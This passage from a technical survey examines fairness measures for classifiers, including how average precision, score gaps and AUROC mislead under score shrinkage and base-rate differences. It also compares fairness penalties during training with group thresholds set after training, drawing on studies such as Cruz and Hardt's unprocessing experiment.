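On a plot of AP against the score gap, both changes appear to halve unfairness without lowering AP. The thresholded gap at 0.5 exposes the second change but not the first, because halving the scores puts everyone below the threshold and makes the gap zero. A threshold set to select a fixed share of people exposes both.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more drastic example. If a model for ovarian cancer divided all its probabilities by 100, doctors following it would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery, but AP would not change. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure strictly proper if only the true probabilities optimise its expected value. AP is not strictly proper, but cross-entropy is, so training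 on cross-entropy alone pulls the scores towards the right scale.

A gap penalty rewards compressing the scores, even though this raises the cross-entropy. In the example, moving the scores halfway to 0.5 adds 0.124 to the cross-entropy and reduces the gap by 0.15, so it lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 0.83. Halving the scores instead lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 1.5. Both values are within the range of 0.2 to 4 that FFB used for its gap penalties.

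A network that can tell the groups apart doesn't have to shrink its scores. It can instead lower A's scores by 0.075 and raise B's by the same amount. The score gap is again 0.15, but cross-entropy falls slightly, to 0.378, which is far better than with shrinking. In a logistic regression with a single feature, by contrast, the ranking can't change as long as the slope stays positive, so the penalty can only flatten the slope or push everyone's scores towards 0 or 1. AP would stay constant while the gap closed, and the plot would show no trade-off.

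The calibration slope is a quick test for shrinkage. It is the coefficient on the model's log-odds in a logistic regression of the true labels on those log-odds. A slope of 1 means the scores have the right spread, and a slope of 2 means the log-odds should be twice as large. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed three sets of probabilities with identical ranking quality and slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. If the slope rises along a trade-off curve, part of the reduction in the score gap is probably due to shrinkage.

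Another remedy is to recalibrate each model on validation data before measuring its score gap, using the same function for everyone. Recalibrating each group separately would bring each group's mean score to its base rate, so every model would have the same gap, equal to the difference in base rates.

### Equal means and unequal decisions

The score gap can also be zero when the groups receive very different decisions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 1.0 and the other half 0.1. Both means are 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier selects all of A and half of B, so the demographic parity gap is 0.50. At a threshold of 0.6, it selects nobody in A and half of B, so the gap is again 0.50 but now favours B.

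Training on the score gap can produce this kind of disagreement. On Adult, with sex as the group, Han and colleagues found in *Retiring ΔDP* that a penalty on mean scores cut the score gap from 25.9 to 1.3 percentage points, but the thresholded gap only from 21.8 to 15.6. Accuracy fell by half a point. A plot of accuracy against the score gap would therefore show near-perfect parity with almost no loss of accuracy, although most of the difference in decisions remained.

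### Comparing whole distributions

Han and colleagues propose replacing both versions of the gap with the area between the groups' cumulative score curves. A cumulative curve gives the share of a group at or below each score, which is one minus the selection rate just above it. The area is therefore

∫ |SR_A(t) − SR_B(t)| dt, for thresholds t from 0 to 1,

or the thresholded gap averaged over all thresholds. The score gap is the same integral with the absolute value taken at the end, so that differences in opposite directions cancel out. In the example with equal means, the selection rates differ by 0.50 at every threshold between 0.1 and 1.0, so the area is 0.45. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It also equals the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, known as the Wasserstein distance.

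Han and colleagues trained a plain network and a network with a score-gap penalty on several data sets. These are averages over ten runs, in percentage points, with the plain network first:

| Task and group | Score gap | Gap at threshold 0.5 | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, sex | 6.73 → 0.39 | 5.49 → 1.02 | 7.12 → 3.30 |
| Income, race | 7.47 → 1.66 | 9.57 → 3.11 | 7.47 → 2.48 |
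| Income, sex | 7.97 → 1.60 | 9.14 → 2.10 | 7.97 → 1.60 |
| KDDCensus, sex | 5.99 → 0.86 | 4.75 → 1.38 | 5.99 → 1.04 |

For the plain networks, the score gap nearly always equals the area, because one group has a higher selection rate at every threshold. The penalty can make the curves cross. On the employment task, the penalty removed 94% of the score gap but only 54% of the area. On the income task with sex as the group, the two measures still agreed after training, so the problem depends on the data.

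From these results, Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the conflict between fairness and accuracy. They also found that adversarial training gave smaller areas than the penalty. But on Adult, with sex as the group, much of the apparent fairness of adversarial training came from a model that had learned very little, since its accuracy was only 76.3% and labelling everyone a low earner gives 75.2%.

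Halving every score also halves the area, from 0.30 to 0.15 in the eight-person example, so the area does not solve the problem of shrinkage. Chuang and Mroueh's check on Adult, which averaged gaps over nine thresholds, has the same limitation. One way to avoid this is to calculate the area from each person's percentile rank in the whole population instead of their score. For the eight people, this gives 0.31 both before and after halving.

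Han and colleagues' second measure is the area between the groups' density curves, which ranges from 0 to 2. Stretching or shrinking the scores does not change its true value, but the measure ignores how far apart the scores are. If everyone in A scored 0.50 and everyone in B scored 0.51, it would be 2, while the area between the cumulative curves would be 0.01. It also requires an estimate of each density, which depends on how much the researcher smooths the data. Its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/5) for N cases, more slowly than the 1/N rate of the cumulative version.

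Averaging the gap over thresholds, as the cumulative area does, can make the measurement steadier. In FFB, Han and colleagues report both the area and the gaps at fixed thresholds. For the unconstrained model on German Credit, with sex as the group, the standard deviation of the area was 36% of its mean, compared with 59% for the demographic parity gap. Averaging can also understate the gap at the threshold in use. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the gap was 13.4 points at a threshold of 0.5, while the area was 5.8. The gap at the chosen threshold is the relevant number if an organisation has fixed that threshold, but the area is more useful if the threshold will change, as in Han and colleagues' example of a college whose numbers of places and applicants vary from year to year.

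### Average precision and the base rate

The accuracy axis has a scale problem of its own, since the AP of a random ranking is close to the base rate. More exactly, for n cases of which P are positive, its expected value is

H/n + (1 − H/n) × (P − 1)/(n − 1), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

A random ranking of 1,000 cases with 100 positives has an expected average precision (AP) of 0.106, close to the base rate of 0.1. In small samples, the expected AP can be well above the base rate. For eight people with four positives, it is 0.62 against a base rate of 0.5, so the example's AP of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks.

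*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows how much class balance affects average precision (AP) and precision, using one classifier at one threshold. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, AP was 0.918. With 100 positives and 1,900 negatives, it was 0.463, although the classifier separated the two classes equally well. Precision at the threshold fell from 94.4% to 47.2%.

The same effect can give a model a lower AP on the task it does much better. FFB's unconstrained model reached an AP of 0.62 on Bank Marketing, where about 11% of cases are positive, and 0.89 on German Credit, where 70% are. Its AUROC (another name for AUC) was 0.94 on Bank Marketing and 0.79 on German Credit.

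Average precision (AP) depends on the base rate. This does not affect comparisons between methods tested on the same data, but a loss of 0.02 in AP on one data set is not comparable with the same loss on another, and averaging AP losses across data sets has no clear meaning. The area under the precision-recall-gain curve is a rescaled version of AP, proposed to remove this dependence. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for analysing models, reports a previously unknown flaw in the original way of calculating this area. The curve often has no well-defined starting point, so the toolbox also offers a partial area that leaves out the beginning.

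### Does AP favour one group?

A more serious objection to AP is that it may reward improvements for one group over improvements for the other. This is the argument of *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, by Matthew McDermott, Haoran Zhang and colleagues. It starts from two formulas. For each positive case with score t, let FPR(t) be the share of negatives scoring at or above t, and SR(t) the share of all cases scoring at or above t. Averaging over the positive cases,

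- AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t);
- AP = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of FPR(t)/SR(t).

Both measures count the negatives ranked above each positive. AP divides that count by the selection rate SR(t), which is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there affect AP more.

Eight people are ranked in the order negative, positive, positive, positive, negative, negative, negative, positive. Swapping the first two people corrects a mistake at the top, and swapping the last two corrects one at the bottom. Each swap raises AUROC by 0.0625, but the first raises AP by 0.125 and the second by 0.018. If the top pair belongs to group A and the bottom pair to group B, a developer choosing between the swaps by AP would correct the mistake in group A.

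Swapping a negative at rank k with a positive at rank k + 1 raises AP by m/(k(k + 1)P), where the positive is the m-th positive from the top and P is the number of positives. A correction higher in the ranking usually raises AP by more, but not always, contrary to what McDermott and colleagues state. If five negatives come first, followed by five positives, a negative and a positive, swapping ranks 11 and 12 raises AP by 0.008, while swapping ranks 5 and 6 raises it by 0.006. Such exceptions occur only when most of the highest-scored items are negatives, so the tendency holds for any reasonable classifier.

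#### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem applies this to two groups. If scores are perfectly calibrated in the group with the lower base rate, then as that base rate approaches zero, the most valuable correction for AP is almost certainly within the other group. With a base rate of 1%, a calibrated group has a mean score of 0.01, so at most 2% of its members can score 0.5 or higher. Nearly all of the group's members are low in the ranking, where corrections add little to AP.

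The theorem describes a limit, so it gives no figure for a group whose base rate is half or a third of the other group's. It also covers only the single best correction, not the total effect of training or model selection. A demographic parity penalty works against the calibration condition when base rates differ, so the theorem fits the unconstrained end of a trade-off curve better than the end with small gaps.

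#### The experiments

McDermott and colleagues first tested the effect on simulated data, with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, with 200 people per group, they made 50 corrections to the ranking, each time choosing the one that most improved AP or AUROC. In the other, with 100 people per group, they tried 15 random rearrangements of the ranking at each step, moving people by up to three places, and kept the best. They repeated both experiments on 20 simulated data sets.

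Optimising AUROC improved the ranking in both groups at about the same rate. Optimising average precision favoured the group with the higher base rate in both experiments, and in the second it made the ranking in the other group worse. The direction of the effect is clear, but the set-up is extreme because a group of 100 with a base rate of 1% has on average one positive case, so its AUROC depends on where the model ranks one person.

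The test on real data used boosted decision trees trained on Adult, COMPAS, law school records and hospital records, with many settings and group weights. The groups were defined by sex and race. Each model's overall AP and AUROC on validation data were then compared with its AUROC difference between the groups on test data. If AP favours the group with the higher base rate, models with a high AP should have a larger AUROC difference in that group's favour.

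Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. Where the base rates differed more, AP favoured the group with the higher base rate more strongly than AUROC did. Across the eight combinations of data set and group, the rank correlation between the difference in base rates and the strength of the effect was 0.905 (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence for a general law, since the eight points come from only four data sets and the two points from each data set share most of their data. The ratios of base rates were also far below the ratio of five used in the simulation. McDermott and colleagues describe the effect on real data as mild.

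They recommend against AP wherever fairness between groups is a concern, and prefer AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind. They accept AP where false positives are expensive and equity is not an issue, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. For trade-off plots, AP is most dangerous when researchers use it to select models. A demographic parity gap would not reveal the resulting damage, because it doesn't measure how well the model ranks people within each group.

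#### Replies since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal. Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They see no reason to call AUROC misleading when positives are rare. They also object that the area under the precision-recall curve has no clear interpretation and ignores true negatives, which are usually relevant in medicine.

The preference for the precision-recall area on imbalanced data, which McDermott and colleagues criticise, is still common. They had found 424 papers that expressed it, 167 of them without a citation. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance, because many false positives may amount to a low false positive rate. *VAE-Inf* (2026) adds that a large improvement on the rare class may barely change AUROC. These are good reasons to look at precision when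 people will act only on the highest scores, but they don't answer the objection about which groups' mistakes a measure prioritises.

### Accuracy, AUROC and measures for each group

Every replacement for average precision (AP) also leaves something out. Accuracy can be high even for a model that always predicts the more common class, and it weights false positives and false negatives equally. But it measures actual decisions, so it belongs on a plot with the demographic parity or equalised odds gap computed at the same threshold. The theory of the best achievable trade-off with fairness also uses accuracy, and its results do not carry over to AP.

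AUROC does not change with the base rate if the score distributions among positives and among negatives stay the same. Like AP, it does not depend on the scale of the scores. Baygin and colleagues' three sets of probabilities all had an AUROC of 0.825.

Calculating AP separately for each group has two problems as a check on whether a model disadvantages either group. Groups with different base rates can have different APs even if the model ranks both equally well. And a measure calculated within groups doesn't show whether one group's scores are too high relative to the other's. In the eight-person example, both groups have an AP and an AUROC of 1.0, yet the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps at threshold 0.5 are both 0.50. The only ranking mistake is between the groups, where a negative in A ranks above a positive in B.

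Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in medical data. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no classifier had a statistically significant race difference in AUROC. But at the shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the median difference was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and at the second it was 6. Reporting only AUROC by race would have missed an equalised odds gap in most of these models.

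Measures of ranking between groups partly supply this missing information. The cross-group AUC, or xAUC, is the probability that a positive from one group outranks a negative from another. In the eight-person example, it is 1.0 for positives in A against negatives in B, but 0.75 for positives in B against negatives in A. With k groups there are k² such values, including the comparisons within groups. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to one per group by counting every positive-negative pair with at least one member from that group.

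In a test of PREVENT, an equation for predicting cardiovascular disease, on 166,088 people, the AUC within groups was almost the same for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients (0.781 and 0.777), but this group-level AUC was 0.710 and 0.785. Such a difference can arise because the groups' true risks differ as well as because the model ranks one group wrongly, so it is a reason to investigate, not proof of unfairness. The group-level AUC can also hide an imbalance that xAUC shows. In the example of eight people, it is 0.917 for both groups because A and B share all the pairs between them.

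| Measure | Changes with the base rate | Changes if all scores are halved | Can detect a shift between the groups' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a fixed threshold | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| AP, everyone together | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUROC, everyone together | No | No | Yes |
| AP for each group | Yes | No | No |
| AUROC for each group | No | No | No |
| Cross-group AUC | No | No | Yes |
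| Cross-entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a general comparison of training methods, plotting both AP and AUROC against a thresholded gap is a cheap safeguard, since the scores already exist. If the two plots rank the methods differently, the ranking depends on how much weight mistakes at the top deserve. Where the model will support a particular decision, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure that includes the costs of errors, such as net benefit. With a decision threshold of t, net benefit is

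(true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of cases.

At the 10% threshold often used for the ovarian cancer model, nine unnecessary advanced operations cancel out the benefit of one correct operation. A further recommendation is to plot the distribution of scores separately for positive and negative cases. Splitting that plot by group as well would show whether scores have shrunk and whether groups with the same mean score have different spreads.

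## Penalties compared with thresholds set after training

A developer can instead leave the training loss unchanged, train the most accurate model available, and then set a separate threshold for each group. In theory, this loses no accuracy compared with a penalty if the scores are the true probabilities, because the optimal classifier under the fairness constraint also applies a threshold to each group. Real scores are only estimates, so the two methods have to be compared by experiment. The largest experiment, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), found no loss of accuracy on tables of personal records.

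### Choosing the thresholds

A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold falls. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and choosing at random between two thresholds gives a point on the straight line joining their points. Hardt and colleagues call a classifier that uses thresholds in this way "derived", because each decision depends only on the person's score and group, and possibly on chance.

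Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. If one group is harder to predict, its ROC curve is lower, and the other groups have to drop below their own curves to match its rates. No single threshold can produce a point below a group's curve, so some decisions for those groups must be random. Allowing a small gap between groups can make this unnecessary. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, the classifier needed no random decisions when the larger of the gaps in the two rates was allowed to reach 0.05.

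Cruz and Hardt find the best thresholds for any permitted gap with a linear programme. The unknowns are each group's true and false positive rates. The programme maximises accuracy while keeping the groups' rates within the permitted distance of each other, and it allows only rates achievable given each group's ROC curve. Once the model has scored the data, solving the programme usually takes a few seconds.

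### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Hundreds of papers report improvements over post-processing. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors have distorted such comparisons.

One is that researchers usually require post-processing to remove the gap completely, while a model trained for fairness keeps some gap. In the earlier example of two groups with evenly spread probabilities, exact demographic parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, but allowing a gap of 0.05 lowers it by only 0.80 points. A penalised model that stopped at 0.05 would appear 0.45 points more accurate than post-processing, even if both used the same scores.

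The other error is comparing methods with unequal base models. A new method may use a larger network or more tuning than the post-processed model it is compared with. If the new method then has the better trade-off curve, the reason may be that its base model predicts better, not that it loses less accuracy when closing the gap.

### Unprocessing

Removing the second error requires the unconstrained counterpart of a constrained model. Cruz and Hardt obtain it by "unprocessing", which means keeping the constrained model's scores and choosing the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, with no limit on the gap.

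Invented figures for two models illustrate the procedure. The plain model is more accurate than the constrained model but has a larger gap, so neither dominates the other.

| Thresholds | Plain model: accuracy, gap | Constrained model: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 81.5%, 0.30 | 79.0%, 0.08 |
| Best for accuracy alone | 81.5%, 0.30 | 80.6%, 0.28 |
| Best with a gap of at most 0.08 | 79.8%, 0.08 | 79.1%, 0.08 |

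The plain model has the better scores when there is no limit on the gap (second row), and it also does better when both models have the same limit (third row). The constrained model's advantage in the first row came entirely from its thresholds.

Unprocessing works because the decisions that group thresholds can produce depend only on how a model ranks people within each group. If fairness training lowers all of one group's scores without changing their order, a lower threshold for that group reverses the change exactly. Training for fairness can therefore beat post-processing only if it produces a better ranking within at least one group.

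A model that is more accurate with no limit on the gap is not guaranteed to be more accurate at every smaller gap, so Cruz and Hardt checked this on real data. On an income prediction task, they compared the model with the highest accuracy to the model with the best average of accuracy and fairness. The first model was still more accurate after unprocessing, and its post-processed curve dominated the other model's curve. Other pairs of models gave the same result.

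### The experiment with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt mainly used data from a US census survey to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. Each of these five tasks included between 0.6 and 2.3 million people. They ran each task once with four racial groups and once with only Black and White people. An eleventh scenario used MEPS, a survey of 49,075 people, to predict heavy use of medical services.

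They used four standard models: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Five fairness methods gave 16 further pairings:

- learned fair representations and a correlation remover, which both alter the data before training, each with all four models;
- the reductions approach in its random-mixture form, with all four models;
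- the reductions approach in its grid-search form, with every model except the neural network;
- FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints.

Cruz and Hardt trained 50 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters for each of the 20 combinations, which makes 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 in total. For the census tasks, they used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, and used the validation data to set its thresholds for permitted gaps spaced 0.01 apart.

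In every scenario and at every size of gap, the post-processed versions of this single model dominated the other models on the test data or matched them to within a 95% confidence interval. The intervals on MEPS were wide, so the comparison there could have missed a modest advantage for another method.

The five two-group scenarios are a weaker test than they might seem, because in four of them the most accurate model had an equalised odds gap below 0.1 without any intervention. In two of those four, the gap was below 0.01. With four groups, the gap on the income task was 0.38.

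The chosen model used gradient boosting in all the main census tasks, but in two of them its training data had gone through the correlation remover, and in another it came from the grid search. This may be chance, because 250 of the 300 gradient-boosted models in each scenario used some fairness method. Still, strictly speaking, the experiment supports post-processing the most accurate model from a wide search, however that model was trained.

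#### Training time

Both versions of the reductions approach took ten to a hundred times as long to train as plain gradient boosting. FairGBM and setting thresholds both added relatively little time. Setting thresholds saves more time when plotting a whole trade-off curve, because each new limit on the gap requires only another linear programme, whereas each new penalty strength requires another training run.

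Some fairness methods reached a higher test accuracy than plain gradient boosting. Cruz and Hardt suggest that this may be partly because those methods trained for much longer.

#### What the experiment leaves open

None of the 20 combinations was a neural network with a gap penalty in its loss, so Fair Mixup and the penalties in FFB remain untested against this baseline. The neural networks were plain, trained on altered data, or trained through the reductions approach. The experiment also used accuracy and equalised odds, so it does not directly settle comparisons that use AP or demographic parity.

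Group thresholds change the decisions but not the scores, so AP calculated from the original scores stays the same while the thresholded gap falls to zero. Using that AP to compare post-processing with penalties would make post-processing look too good, because the decisions no longer follow the ranking that AP measures. A fairer method is to shift each group's scores until one shared threshold gives the same decisions. In the earlier example of eight people, thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B are equivalent to subtracting 0.2 from A's scores, adding 0.2 to B's, and using 0.5 for everyone. After this shift, AP rises from 0.95 to 1.0, and the score gap falls from 0.30 to 0.10, now in B's favour.

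Shifted scores are fair only at the threshold the developer shifted them for. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which requires repeating the post-processing for each new acceptance rate. A user who expects to change the threshold often may prefer a model whose whole score distributions are similar across groups.

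### When post-processing fails

The theory behind post-processing requires scores close to the true probabilities. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases where this condition fails and post-processing does no better than chance.

Suppose two groups are equally large, and 90% of group A and 10% of group B are truly positive. One yes-or-no feature matches the true label for 80% of people, whatever their group and label. A classifier that follows the feature is 80% accurate and satisfies equalised odds exactly, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

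The most accurate unconstrained classifier accepts everyone in group A and rejects everyone in group B, which is 90% accurate and ignores the feature. Post-processing cannot recover the feature's information from these decisions, because everyone in a group has received the same one. The only post-processed rules that satisfy equalised odds therefore treat the two groups identically, and their accuracy is 50%.

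The failure disappears if the model outputs probabilities instead of decisions. In group A, the true probability is 0.97 with the feature and 0.69 without it. In group B, it is 0.31 with the feature and 0.03 without it. Thresholds of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B select exactly the people with the feature, which brings accuracy back to 80%. A developer who plans to post-process should therefore keep the scores and train with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy.

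Post-processing a model's probabilities is not enough if the model is too restricted. Woodworth and colleagues also consider linear models that may use only one input. The model with the lowest squared error uses group membership, so its scores again contain no information about the feature. Post-processing it gives a squared error of 0.25, while a fair linear model with one input achieves 0.16 or less. Strong regularisation can have the same effect. They conclude that fairness has to be part of training, and propose training under approximate fairness constraints on one half of the data and post-processing on the other.

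Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. They explain this by saying that gradient boosting probably gets close to the true probabilities on large tables, though it may get less close on smaller data sets such as MEPS. They leave images and text to future work.

### Why random flipping falls short

Some post-processing methods flip a share of a model's decisions at random. Chai and colleagues prove that this usually loses more accuracy than necessary.

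A model with a fixed threshold gives each group one pair of true and false positive rates. Suppose a group has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and equalised odds requires lowering its true positive rate to 0.6. Rejecting a random quarter of the accepted people does this and lowers the false positive rate to 0.15. Raising the threshold instead rejects the people with the lowest scores, who are more likely to be truly negative than those rejected at random, so the false positive rate falls further, perhaps to 0.08.

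The proof applies the same idea to both groups at once. Starting from any result of random flipping, it lowers both groups' false positive rates by the same amount until one group reaches its ROC curve. This keeps the differences between the groups, and therefore the equalised odds gap, the same while reducing the classifier's mistakes. The argument assumes that the ROC curves are concave. It does not count against Cruz and Hardt's procedure, which already uses the whole ROC curve.

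A second problem is that target rates flipping can reach on the training data may be out of reach on new data. The reachable rates depend on the model's error rates, which are usually lower on the training data than on the test data. Suppose a group's true and false positive rates are 0.9 and 0.1 in training but 0.8 and 0.2 in testing. On the training data, flipping can reach a target true positive rate of 0.85 and false positive rate of 0.12. On the test data, a false positive rate of 0.12 allows a true positive rate of at most 0.48. Conversely, a frontier calculated from the test labels may contain points that no rule learned from the training data could reach.

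### A frontier from four rates

Chai and colleagues use the upper bound described earlier to avoid both problems. It maximises accuracy over a "confusion vector" of four numbers, the true positive and true negative rates of the two groups. Each group's accuracy ceiling comes from the better of two models, one trained on everybody and one on that group alone. Using several random starts makes the ceilings more reliable.

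Chai and colleagues found that the frontier for equalised odds was almost flat on all three data sets they plotted, and they take this as evidence that the criterion need not reduce accuracy. But the ceilings limit only each group's accuracy, not which combinations of rates a model can reach, so the bound can overstate the accuracy that is achievable. In the earlier example of two groups with evenly spread probabilities, the best possible accuracy is 71.25% in each group. Setting all four rates to 0.7125 stays within every ceiling and leaves no equalised odds gap, so the bound shows no loss, but the true loss is 0.56 points. For demographic parity the bound also shows no loss, while the true loss is 1.25 points. A method far below this frontier may therefore have little room to improve.

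### Retraining the last layer

Chai and colleagues also propose a method between full retraining and post-processing. They train a network normally, freeze everything except the final layer, and compress the network's features to two numbers per person. The new final layer uses these two numbers and a separate constant for each group. Changing only the constants is equivalent to setting group thresholds. Also changing the weights on the two numbers can reorder people within a group, which thresholds cannot do.

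The paper approximates the two numbers with a normal distribution in each combination of group and label, which makes the gap differentiable. The four rates then change smoothly with the layer's weights, and training maximises accuracy minus λ times the gap. The paper proves that, if the ROC curves are concave, the best version with no equalised odds gap is more accurate than the best result of random flipping.

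They tested the method on COMPAS with race as the group, and on Adult and CelebA with sex. The CelebA task was to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive". The table gives averages over three runs. The gap is the sum of the two differences, in percentage points.

| Method | COMPAS: accuracy, gap | Adult: accuracy, gap | CelebA: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 65.6%, 38.9 | 85.2%, 20.7 | 82.7%, 26.4 |
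| Random flipping | 62.4%, 7.3 | 82.9%, 10.3 | 80.9%, 12.3 |
| Group thresholds | 63.6%, 2.2 | 82.1%, 3.0 | 80.8%, 5.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.9%, 1.0 | 83.5%, 3.1 | 81.5%, 3.0 |

Last-layer retraining dominated group thresholds on accuracy and gap size for COMPAS and CelebA. On Adult, it was 1.3 points more accurate with almost the same gap. The accuracy differences are uncertain because there were only three runs and the accuracy of group thresholds had standard deviations of up to 1.3 points. The smaller gap on CelebA is better supported, because both methods' gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.9.

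For demographic parity, retraining had no clear advantage over post-processing. On CelebA, retraining reached 81.2% accuracy with a gap of 2.9 points, while a post-processing method that adjusts the scores reached 81.3% accuracy with a gap of 3.1 points.

Chai and colleagues derived a formula to predict the accuracy loss at zero gap, assuming normally distributed log-odds with the same spread in every combination of group and label. It predicted losses of 1.3 points on COMPAS, 4.4 on Adult and 2.9 on CelebA, while the measured losses were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.1. Small gaps remained when the losses were measured, which may explain part of the difference from the predictions, but the formula looks too rough to guide a choice of method.

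These results do not contradict Cruz and Hardt's. Chai and colleagues used one network design per data set and did not search for the most accurate base model. If that network's scores were far from the true probabilities, retraining could have improved the ranking. They also did not compare their method with a gap penalty on the whole network, so the table does not show whether penalties or thresholds work better.

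### Fitting thresholds in practice

Post-processing can fail when developers fit the thresholds to the same data that trained the model. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used Fairlearn's threshold tool this way in eight evaluations from fields such as criminal justice, lending and education. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so its scores on that data are a poor guide to its scores for new people.

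On a set of student records, the tool widened a random forest's demographic parity gap from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla fitted the thresholds to held-out data instead, the gap fell to 0.007. On MEPS, the same change turned an increase in the gap into a decrease. With logistic regression and gradient boosting, however, the gap shrank less with held-out data than before on both data sets.

Across all eight evaluations, the tool narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 0.05. Four of the five failures at large gaps came from tiny groups. The gap was the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates of any group, and the COMPAS test set, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. All four failures disappeared once Narla excluded groups with fewer than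 30 test records. The finding that small gaps widened rests on few cases, two of which come from one set of farm loans.

Narla's accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The original models used the standard threshold, while the tool maximised balanced accuracy, so the comparison mixes the effect of the fairness constraint with that of the new objective. On one set of consumer loans, the tool made the predicted default rates for the lowest and highest income groups almost equal, but the gradient boosting model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%. Narla acknowledges that a model with thresholds set for balanced accuracy alone would have separated the two effects. Unprocessing with balanced accuracy as the objective would produce such a model.

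In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) extend post-processing to several criteria at once. Their method finds the best rates inside each group's ROC region, then combines thresholds and random flips to reach them. They limited the differences in selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision to 0.05 each, and averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

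On the census income task with five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. An oracle that set the same model's decisions using the test labels also reached 69%, so almost none of the loss came from fitting the rule to a finite sample. Most of the loss came from enforcing the criteria together. An earlier post-processing method that targeted only demographic parity kept 78% accuracy with a gap of 0.06, but its difference in precision between groups was 0.35. The oracle used the same model's scores, so the experiment does not show whether retraining could have done better.

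### Decisions without group membership

Using group thresholds requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. A lender may not have this information, and US credit law may forbid its use, as explained in the discussion of the optimal classifier. A gap penalty needs group membership only during training. Cruz and Hardt applied their thresholds using each person's race, so their result does not show which approach is better for a developer who lacks that information.

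*Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) objects that most post-processing methods share this requirement, and proposes one that does not and that tries to change as few predictions as possible. *CAFP* (2026) avoids the requirement by averaging the model's outputs for two queries about each person. FRAPPÉ, which Zhao and Ng describe and use as a baseline, avoids it by adding a correction based on the person's features to the output of a trained model. It learns the correction by minimising the change in predictions plus λ times a fairness penalty, so it applies the penalty after the original training instead of during it.

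Zhao and Ng apply the same objective to their weighted average of two models. The second model can be very simple. On the Adult dataset, it uses only years of education. The weight can also vary with a person's features. Neither model needs the person's group as an input, although Zhao and Ng warn that features such as education can still stand in for it.

In the experiments in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, predictors that used group membership were generally more accurate than those that did not. Their gaps were larger before post-processing, but in most cases they were fairer afterwards. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) proves that, with high probability, a post-processed classifier stays within the chosen limit on the gap for the whole population, as long as that limit is not too small for the available data.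 This result holds whether or not the classifier uses group membership.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, developed a training method and a post-processing method, neither of which needs group membership at decision time. They also tested the two together on two tabular data sets, training until the equalised odds gap fell below a target and then post-processing. The combination sometimes helped slightly, but its results generally lay between those of the two methods alone. A developer who already uses one method is therefore unlikely to gain much by adding the other.

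### Images and text

Networks for images and text learn their own features, so a penalty during training could change which features they learn, while thresholds only act on the resulting scores. Penalties are therefore most likely to outperform thresholds on images and text, but the evidence is thin. Chai and colleagues' CelebA results compare thresholds with retraining only the last layer. Zhang and colleagues also used CelebA, but they compared training methods and post-processing methods separately and did not combine the two on that dataset.

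Other image studies use "post-processing" for different techniques. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) judged post-processing weak, but the methods it tested alter the input images to hide sensitive information. *Fair-FLIP* (2025), on detecting faked images, includes both a fairness penalty in the loss and a threshold method among its baselines. The threshold method searches for one global threshold that maximises fairness, so it is less flexible than setting a separate threshold for each group.

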